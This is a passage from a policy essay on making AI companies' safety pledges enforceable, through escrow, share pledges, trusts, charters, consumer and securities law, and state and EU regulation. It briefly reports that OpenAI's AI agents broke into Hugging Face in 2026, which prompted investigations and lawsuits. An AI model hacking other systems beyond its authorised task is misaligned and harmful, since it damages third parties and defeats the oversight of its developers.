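A safety pledge would need a different kind of panel from one that reviews declarations of AGI. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI, so the main risk was a premature declaration, which a review panel could prevent. A company that has promised to stop at a certain level of danger gains by never declaring that it has reached it, so a panel that waits for a declaration would have nothing to review. The panel must be able to start a review itself, or the contract must keep each new model off the market until the panel clears it.

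On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the AGI clause. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers, including Amazon, with which it had a $50 billion arrangement, and Microsoft had reportedly considered suing. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI may use any cloud provider, while Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and a capped share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". A person familiar with Microsoft's position said "we gave up exclusivity in return for certainty" (*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, The Irish Times, 2026).

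OpenAI never used the clause, but traded it for the freedom to sell elsewhere. The companies replaced its vague trigger with dates and amounts that any accountant could check. Such terms suit a commercial deal, but a safety pledge can't simply copy them, because nobody knows in which year a model will become dangerous.

The clause might also have served the public by keeping AGI out of the hands of OpenAI's largest commercial partner, but the public had no say in its removal. Suppose dropping such a clause is worth $20 billion to Microsoft and costs OpenAI $5 billion. Both gain if Microsoft pays OpenAI any amount between those figures, and they will make the deal even if it costs everyone else $100 billion.

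### Hostages

Rulers used to guarantee treaties by sending their children to live at the other side's court. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in a 1983 article that businesses often do something similar by handing over something valuable that they will lose if they break an agreement. He added that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the plainer one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her.

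Money held as security is as attractive to the receiver as to the giver. If OpenAI held $2 billion of Anthropic's money and could keep it after a breach, OpenAI would have a reason to decide that Anthropic had broken its promise. A neutral bank should therefore hold the money, an arrangement called *escrow*, and give it to a charity that neither company controls if Anthropic breaks its promise. The bank's instructions might be to return the money on a certain date unless a named evaluator has certified a breach.

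Let c be the chance that courts can still make the company pay ordinary penalties when the time comes, and H the sum held as security. If the bank hands over the security after every detected breach, the credibility condition becomes

$$d\,(cL+H)\ge G$$

In the earlier example (G = $10 billion, L = $15 billion and d = 0.8), a 30 percent chance of escaping the courts made cheating profitable. With $2 billion in escrow, the expected loss is 0.8 × ($10.5 billion + $2 billion) = $10 billion, which equals G, so the firm has no reason to cheat. A fairly small deposit can be enough to deter cheating when other penalties already offset most of the gain.

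A deposit is also a better signal of a firm's intentions than a signature. Suppose the $2 billion earns 4 percent in escrow and would earn 10 percent in the business. An honest firm gives up $120 million a year in returns and eventually gets its deposit back, while a firm that plans to cheat gives up the same returns and also expects to lose $1.6 billion.

A company that doesn't want to tie up its cash can buy a *bond*, a promise by a bank or insurer to pay if the company breaks its word. The bond's price is a poor guide to whether the company will keep its word, because the company normally has to reimburse the insurer. American law has required coal companies to post bonds for restoring the land since 1977, but some states let large, financially healthy firms guarantee their own obligations. Three of the biggest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and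 2016, and the states had the firms' own promises instead of money. AI companies may well ask for the same exemption, arguing that they too are large and financially healthy.

### A fixed sum or a share of the firm

A $1 billion bond would be large for most contracts, but it is only about 0.2 percent of the $488 billion that the winner in the Windfall Clause example would owe each year. If the company deposited the $1 billion today at 4 percent annual interest, the deposit would grow to $3.8 billion by 2060, still less than three days' worth of payments. No bank or insurer could guarantee the full obligation.

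A shareholding rises in value as the company does. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by October 2025, when its stake was worth about $135 billion. The two companies rewrote the AGI clause in their contract and then scrapped it, but Microsoft kept its shares, which would gain value if OpenAI built AGI, without anyone having to define AGI. A charity could benefit in the same way if an AI company placed shares in a trust for it.

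The company could instead give the trust *warrants*, which are rights to buy new shares later at a fixed price. Share options work the same way, and Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook options show how valuable such rights can become. In 2012 he paid $3.6 million, or six cents each, for 60 million shares worth about $2 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues use the same options to argue that the Windfall Clause is legal.

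The table compares these kinds of security for a hypothetical company that is worth $1 trillion today and would be worth $50 trillion if it earned $5 trillion a year.

| Security | Worth today | Worth after the windfall |
|---|---|---|
| Bond of $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion, plus any interest |
| 10 percent of the shares | $100 billion | $5 trillion |
| Warrants for 10 percent, at a price that values the company at $10 trillion | Very little | About $4 trillion |

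At that point, the right to $488 billion a year forever would be worth about $5 trillion, so the shares would cover nearly all of it. The warrants would cover most of it, but because they would cost the company's owners little today, they are no better evidence of sincerity than a signature. They also depend less on sincerity, since the trust would already own the warrants and would not have to ask the winner for a donation.

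When a company issues more shares, each existing share represents a smaller fraction of the company. OpenAI's recent funding rounds had cut Microsoft's stake from 32.5 to about 27 percent by October 2025, a loss of roughly a sixth. A trust could ask for the right to receive extra shares in each round, but new investors would bear the cost and might object.

Shares can also secure a promise to stop. Suppose releasing a forbidden model would raise a company's value by 5 percent, and the chance of detection is 80 percent. To deter the release, the company would need to pledge about 6 percent of its shares, and that percentage stays the same however large the company becomes. The forfeit would fall on the shareholders who stood to gain from the release, including those who bought shares after the company made its promise.

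### Defiance, bankruptcy and release

A winner that can ignore the courts is the hardest case. It could refuse to pay dividends to the trust, issue many new shares to its friends, or move its best models into another company. Cash in a foreign bank is much safer, but the amount would be too small to matter against the trillions at stake. As a compromise, the trust could sell some of its shares every year, while the company still obeys the courts, and invest the proceeds elsewhere. The trust would give up some growth in exchange for money the winner cannot seize.

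A company close to bankruptcy poses the opposite problem, because its shares are nearly worthless and the threat of losing them won't stop it from releasing a dangerous model as a last gamble. The threat of losing cash it deposited years earlier still would. (American courts can undo a transfer made within two years before bankruptcy if the company was already insolvent and received too little in return, so the company has to deposit the money while it is financially healthy.) Shares are therefore the better security for a promise to share profits, and cash for a promise to stop, although a company as large as Anthropic might need to put up both.

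If the company moves abroad, the money in escrow stays where it is. The contract can also make the security payable if the company relocates, merges or sells its main models, unless the new owner takes on the same promise. Without this term, the trust might be left with shares in a company that no longer owns anything valuable.

The parties to a contract can also agree to cancel it. Schelling's house buyer could pay a modest sum to have his bet cancelled, and Microsoft and OpenAI needed nobody else's consent to drop the AGI clause. Two laboratories that had promised each other to hold back a release could likewise cancel the promise once both wanted to release. England's 1999 Act can prevent this. Once a named beneficiary has told the company that it accepts the promise, the parties cannot cancel it without the beneficiary's consent, unless the contract reserves their right to do so. An irrevocable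 trust would restrict the parties even more.

A contract that nobody can change would lock in the mistakes its drafters made in 2026, when they could hardly have known what "safe" would mean in 2035. A better contract would allow changes that the beneficiary approves, but only after a one-year delay. During that year, the company's rivals would learn that it wanted to be released from its promise while it was still bound by it.

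## Company charters, trusts and public-benefit status

Two companies that have signed a contract can cancel it if both want to. A company that expects to be tempted to break a commitment can instead give the decision to people with less to gain from breaking it. This lowers G, the gain from a breach in the credibility condition, for whoever makes the decision. A chief executive who owns shares might make billions of dollars by releasing a model that the company had promised to hold back, while a trustee who owns none would make nothing. But rivals can rely on the trustee only if she has the power to block the release and nobody can remove her before she uses it.

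### Who decides, and who can change that

AI companies have tried to make their commitments binding through several legal structures, often in combination. A nonprofit can control a business, and the law requires the nonprofit to use its assets for its stated purpose. A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) has ordinary shareholders, but its charter also names a public purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, a PBC's directors must balance that purpose against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of people the company affects. A company can also give outside trustees a special class of shares that carries votes but no right to profits.

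| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | What a change costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The state attorney general, the nonprofit's directors, occasionally a donor | The nonprofit's directors, if the attorney general does not object | A public review, possibly a long one |
| Public-benefit status | Shareholders with 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed | The board and a majority of votes | Very little, if the owners agree |
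| Special voting shares | Whoever holds them | Usually the company, with the holder's consent | Whatever the holder demands |
| Outside trustees | The trustees | The trustees, or a large majority of shareholders if the terms allow it | Gathering the votes, and bad publicity |

Public-benefit status is the weakest of these three commitments. The people meant to benefit cannot sue, and a Delaware court will accept almost any balance between profit and public benefit that informed directors with no personal stake might reasonably strike. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only a simple majority of its shares, rather than two-thirds, to vote for giving up the status.

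xAI gave it up almost unnoticed. Musk's company registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. State records showed the change, but it drew little attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025. Musk had spent most of that time suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Large models turned out to be very expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

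Like the Windfall Clause, this was a pledge about extreme profits, but it was more likely to be paid. The nonprofit already controlled the company and was entitled to whatever remained, so it would not have to sue a company that had made those profits and refused to donate.

OpenAI could still renegotiate the cap with the investors whose returns it limited. In 2023 it reportedly agreed to let the caps rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 200 times after four years and 3,800 times after twenty.

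The 2025 restructuring removed the cap on what investors and staff could earn and gave everyone ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. Whether that was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns.

| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's 26 percent |
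|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation does better below about $676 billion and much worse in the extreme case that the cap was written for. (This comparison leaves out a warrant that gives the foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.) The race model shows a similar loss. In the running example, the winner's safety starts at 0.375. It would rise to 1 if both firms pledged 90 percent of the prize to causes they liked fairly well, but only to 0.48 if they pledged 26 percent.

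Altman said in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AI companies. This is a rather weak reason for removing it, because the cap costs investors nothing if competition keeps profits below it. OpenAI's need for money explains the removal better. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

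### Control by the nonprofit

The nonprofit's directors used their power over the company once, in November 2023, when they fired Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that they had no duty to make money for shareholders. Nobody could lawfully overrule them, but Microsoft, other investors and the staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

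OpenAI's staff defended Altman, the chief executive, against the directors whose job was to check him, although earlier cases had suggested that staff are the strongest check on an AI company. The directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its researchers.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. This time the nonprofit form did slow the company down, because the attorney general has to protect a charity's assets when the charity's own directors want to restructure. Delaware's review took more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also petitioned California's attorney general. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners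 of "serious misconceptions", but it had by then agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit.

The two attorneys general let the plan proceed on conditions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product. The foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its board members did not also sit on the company's board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests, which is much stricter than the ordinary PBC rule. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of major governance changes, and it promised California that it would stay in the state.

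On paper, then, a small committee can do what Amodei only says Anthropic would do. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 firing was at least an attempt to do so, though its failure supports his conclusion.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studies these arrangements with Idan Reiter, has similar doubts. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports his view that Altman chose OpenAI's current board and that nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If OpenAI's structure got in the way of a share sale, Fried wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to relax their terms.

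The foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate before blocking a model. If blocking one cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, a $130 billion stake would lose $6.5 billion that could have gone to charity. A director who cares about charitable giving might find that loss harder to accept than a selfish director would.

### Musk's lawsuit

An attorney general who approves a restructuring is unlikely to challenge it afterwards, so any challenge will probably have to come from someone else, who needs *standing*, the legal right to bring the case. Members of the public don't have standing, and donors usually don't either, unless they gave for a specific purpose that a court will treat as a charitable trust. Musk claimed that he had given for such a purpose, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers let him take the claim to trial even though he had given through an intermediary. California's attorney general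 declined to join his lawsuit.

Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted Altman removed, the 2025 restructuring reversed and money repaid. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) gives the sum as $134 billion, while The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives it as $150 billion.

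The three-year deadline that defeated Musk covered the trust claim, and he had only two years to sue for unjust enrichment. He filed in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022, with November 2021 for a third claim, as International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) sets out. The jury's verdict of 18 May 2026 was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. (The appeal that made news that summer was in a separate case, about xAI's trade secrets.)

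Musk's case against OpenAI shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have answered that the nonprofit was still in charge and would receive everything above the cap on investors' returns. Musk said he did not understand how far OpenAI had changed until 2023, but the jury decided that he should have sued sooner. Founders who want their mission enforced could give a named person the right to sue and require the company to notify that person of every change in structure, so that the time limit for suing over each change starts on a known date.

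Musk's case against OpenAI also needed one of the world's richest people behind it to get this far. OpenAI's lawyer called it an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk's ownership of xAI made that easy to argue. The people with enough money and interest to enforce an AI company's mission may often be its rivals.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding, with the purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the company's governance, describes a special class of stock, Class T, that lets outside trustees elect a growing number of directors. The trustees get no profits from the stock and cannot sell it, so an increase in Anthropic's value gives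 them no reason to approve a release.

During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. He was probably right, though partly because the trust has less power than OpenAI's directors had. It can't dismiss the chief executive itself and can act only through the directors it elects.

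By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the trust could in principle elect four of seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust chooses three directors by itself, other shareholders choose three, and the trust nominates the seventh. However, appointing or removing the seventh director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic expects the founders to control. Firing a chief executive takes four votes, and the trust can be sure of only three.

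Outsiders have argued for years over whether shareholders can override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic's description let a large enough majority of shareholders change or abolish the arrangement without the trustees' agreement, and that the company had not published the details. A later post, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, read the company's charter as more protective, saying that Anthropic cannot weaken the holder of the Class T stock while that stock exists and that only the trust can convert it. Both readings could be correct, because protecting the stock does little if shareholders can rewrite the separate agreement that governs the trustees who hold it.

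Fried approves of the shareholders' power to end the trust, which he calls a kill switch. He expects trustees who know that investors can remove them to push the company in a certain direction, but not too far.

### What the stock listing changed

The founders gave themselves more control while preparing the listing. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a deal lawyer, compares seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus. The first draft had no special share for the founders, but a later one created a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Seven founders control the share through a company, and any four can decide how it votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The share has no expiry date but ends once most of the founders have gone.

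So the new shareholders can't force the founders to break a pledge. Amodei would otherwise have had little say, since he owned only about 2 percent of the company before the listing, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported. He would also gain less from a breach if he honoured the founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the offering price, a 2 percent stake was worth about $22 billion. If releasing a forbidden model raised the share price by 10 percent, his stake would gain $2.2 billion, of which he would keep $440 million.

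The trust gained much less from the new structure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees vote on such matters through another special class of shares, allotted almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Fried's kill switch has moved from the investors towards the founders and the staff who have pledged the most stock. They are better holders than a hedge fund, but they built the company and may find it very hard to stop. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

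According to Reuters' account of the same filing, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups after the founders leave. One group will be up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need two annual elections to replace a majority. Even if someone with no interest in the mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit.

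Listing also made the public-benefit duty easier to enforce. While Anthropic was private, shareholders needed 2 percent of the company to sue over the duty, a stake worth $22 billion at the offering price. They now need $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares. Most people who own that much will care more about the share price than the mission, but a safety charity could afford to buy it. Anthropic's directors also have a good defence if shareholders sue them for being too cautious, because the company warned buyers in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

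Anthropic's trustees cannot vote away its financial obligations, however. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, which raised at least $81 billion more. The company could easily get through a pause of several months. If it stopped selling new models for years, however, it would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers that never promised to put humanity first.

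### Whether investors can undo the structure

Fried and Reiter know of only three for-profit businesses that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next few months, though not necessarily all for this reason. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights. It later spun off its ice cream business.

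Fried argues that guardians who use their power can end up with the opposite of what they wanted, as happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. A rival deciding whether to rely on such guardians should therefore expect them to win small arguments, over a few weeks' delay or an extra round of tests, but to lose or avoid the argument over shelving the company's most valuable model.

The 2025 review of OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that these legal structures can constrain a company. OpenAI wanted to remove the nonprofit's control, but after having to justify its plans to two states for more than a year, it kept the nonprofit in charge. An ordinary company could have made the change with a shareholder vote, and xAI dropped its public-benefit status with little public notice. The delay also gave critics time to organise, and the new safety conditions are stricter than anything OpenAI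 first proposed.

But investors still got rid of the profit cap, the part of the old structure that would have cost them most. The review delayed only the change in OpenAI's legal form. The company kept training and releasing models in the meantime, so a rival worried about its conduct gained nothing from the delay. A charter could address this by forbidding the release of any model more capable than those already on the market while a proposal to weaken the guardians is pending. Investors would then lose money every month the dispute lasted, which would give them a reason not to try to weaken the guardians.

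## Laws and regulators that penalise a broken pledge

If enough shareholders agree, they can change a company's charter, but they can't repeal a law. The state can deter companies from breaking voluntary pledges by punishing those that mislead people about what they do, or by requiring companies to publish safety rules and follow them. The first method needs no new legislation, so it already applies to AI companies' public promises, though many of those are too vague for a court to act on.

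### When a broken promise counts as deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against "deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 policy, it must show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable customers. It must also show that the statement or omission was *material*, meaning likely to affect what customers bought or did. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

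A broken promise is harder to challenge legally than a false claim about the present, because a company that changes its mind hasn't necessarily lied. A promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or still advertises it after it stops complying. If Anthropic cut short its 14-day wait while its website still promised one, the FTC could compare the company's logs with the website. The FTC could do very little about a promise as vague as "we would stop", and courts treat a boast like "we take safety seriously" as *puffery*, sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on.

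Materiality is another obstacle, because the FTC asks whether a claim is likely to affect customers' decisions. A hospital may well care whether a developer tested the model it is buying, but few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to delay a later one. A rival that slowed down because of the pledge would have suffered most from the deception, but the test does not cover the rival's decisions.

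A company can also withdraw a promise before acting against it. Gateway Learning, which sold a children's reading course, promised not to share its customers' details, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out details it had already collected. In 2004 it settled FTC charges and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The FTC had a case because those customers had provided their details under the old promise. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, the change applied to models it had not yet built, so a similar case would be much harder to bring.

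The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. The penalty was about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue, but it came seven years after the order.

### What shareholders can sue over

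Securities law protects investors in much the same way. To win a fraud case, shareholders must prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring cases without proving reliance or loss. An insincere promise can be fraud. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that had sold an option to buy shares while secretly intending never to honour it. The buyer won because internal documents showed the seller's intentions, but few plaintiffs have such evidence.

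Vague statements usually don't make companies liable in shareholder suits either. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after violating its standards of business conduct, which the company had publicly praised. Shareholders sued and lost, because the appeal court regarded an ethics code as a statement of aspirations. A 1995 law also protects plans and forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, or if shareholders can't prove that the speaker knew they were false.

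That protection doesn't cover an initial public offering. People who buy the new shares can sue over a false statement in the prospectus without proving intent. But a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong is not a false statement, and Anthropic's warnings about balancing safety against its commercial interests would help it in court.

Shareholders must also have suffered a loss to claim damages. If a company released a model it had promised to hold back and its shares rose, they would have no claim. Securities law is therefore best at punishing breaches that turn out badly for the company. This weakens it as a deterrent, because a firm considering a breach expects the breach to turn out well.

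### The cases after the Hugging Face attack

Regulators began to use these older laws after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information on 14 October. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *Scoop*, and the agency then confirmed them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC is not known to have charged either company since.

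California moved faster, with Attorney General Rob Bonta announcing a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

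The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The Unfair Competition Law claim bears directly on pledges, since Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Giving up the profits would be a powerful remedy, because it would remove the gain from the breach rather than offset it with a fine. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the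 claims.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four measures at length. Each company is to:

1. monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack other systems;
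2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI Accord*, an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, presents the measures as what companies "should" do, and points out that the one-page document has no penalties and no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for them. But the signatories end with a firmer statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

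That sentence matters for an argument in a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The commentary argues that because the companies made their commitments publicly, the FTC could punish any that broke them, so the government has found a way to enforce what is nominally self-regulation. This is plausible for part of the accord. A company that claimed to have an outside auditor and a board committee when it didn't would be making an ordinary false statement. It is less clear how the FTC could enforce a promise of "robust" controls. The commentary asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and whether a clean audit would protect a company from prosecution.

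Critics who see the accord as empty can cite the gaps that the National Law Review lawyers found. The FTC would also have to prove materiality, and its first case would probably end in an order without a fine. The Cato author also worries that, with no list of sanctions, the government might impose a much harsher penalty, such as the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market. A company then can't tell whether breaking the accord would bring no penalty or the loss of its best product. That uncertainty might deter some breaches, but it also lets officials punish a company they dislike for other reasons.

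### Rules that companies write and must then obey

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills some of the gaps in deception law. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new model before releasing it. They must also tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how far the company follows its framework. The attorney general can enforce the law without showing that customers cared about the violation.

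New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. State legislators first passed a much stronger bill. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and imposed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the fines. Illinois has since added its own frontier safety law, SB 315.

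The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers that sign it agree to set their own limits for acceptable risk and to proceed with a model only if it stays within those limits, which is close to what companies promised in Seoul. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in another way.

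The state laws have a loophole. Under SB 53, a company may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge would therefore have been lawful even with the statute in force. A law that enforces companies' own promises may also lead them to promise less, or more vaguely, because such promises carry less legal risk.

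An early complaint showed how much the wording of a pledge matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. California is not known to have penalised the company over this.

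### Fines and stop orders

Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The table shows how long a company with that revenue would take to bring in the amount of the largest fine under each law.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 8 minutes, then 24 |
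| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |

In the running example, the firm gains $10 billion by breaking its pledge. California would have to prove 10,000 separate violations to match that, even if it were certain to catch every one. The European fine is far larger, at $1.95 billion, but would still leave the firm about $8 billion ahead. (The Commission calculates it from the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company pays less. If revenue had been $10 billion the year before, the maximum would be $300 million.)

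An order to withdraw the model works differently, because it cuts off the gain. Suppose the $10 billion comes from releasing a forbidden model and arrives evenly over a year, at about $27.4 million a day. Suppose too that the release is public and plainly breaks the law, so detection is certain. If F is the fine and the regulator stops the model after t days, the firm loses by releasing it when

$$F>27.4\ \text{million}\times t.$$

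To remove the gain, the order has to come within 71 days if the fine is Europe's $1.95 billion, or within 53 minutes if it is California's $1 million. The European fine, though too small on its own, is therefore enough if the regulator is reasonably quick. A regulator that must approve each model before release can remove the gain without a fine, provided the company obeys.

Courts are rarely that quick. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and California filed its suit 118 days later. At $27.4 million a day, the firm in the example would have gained $3.2 billion by then, before any trial. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only within the EU, and the usual penalty for refusing is again a fine of up to 3 percent. Stopping a company from using a model in its own research is even harder, because outsiders can't see when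 the use starts and the company keeps any discoveries after it ends.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the commerce secretary the power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Suspension would be a much bigger threat than any of the fines. But a company could argue for months over whether a danger was imminent, and many of the pledges discussed so far are meant to apply well before a danger reaches that point.

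### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with stronger powers than these for companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Mynavi News describes the law's five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and would have to disclose serious incidents. The government, or testers it approved, would test and audit models, and officials could block the release or internal use of any that posed an unacceptable risk to society. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators, such as those Anthropic now has from METR. Officials could also stop training or deployment if a model reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

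The remaining part would require a company that had trained a model much more capable than earlier ones to wait around 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next, and an agency could extend the wait. This is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors with no human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own 14-day version is a trial of the idea and exempts safety research.

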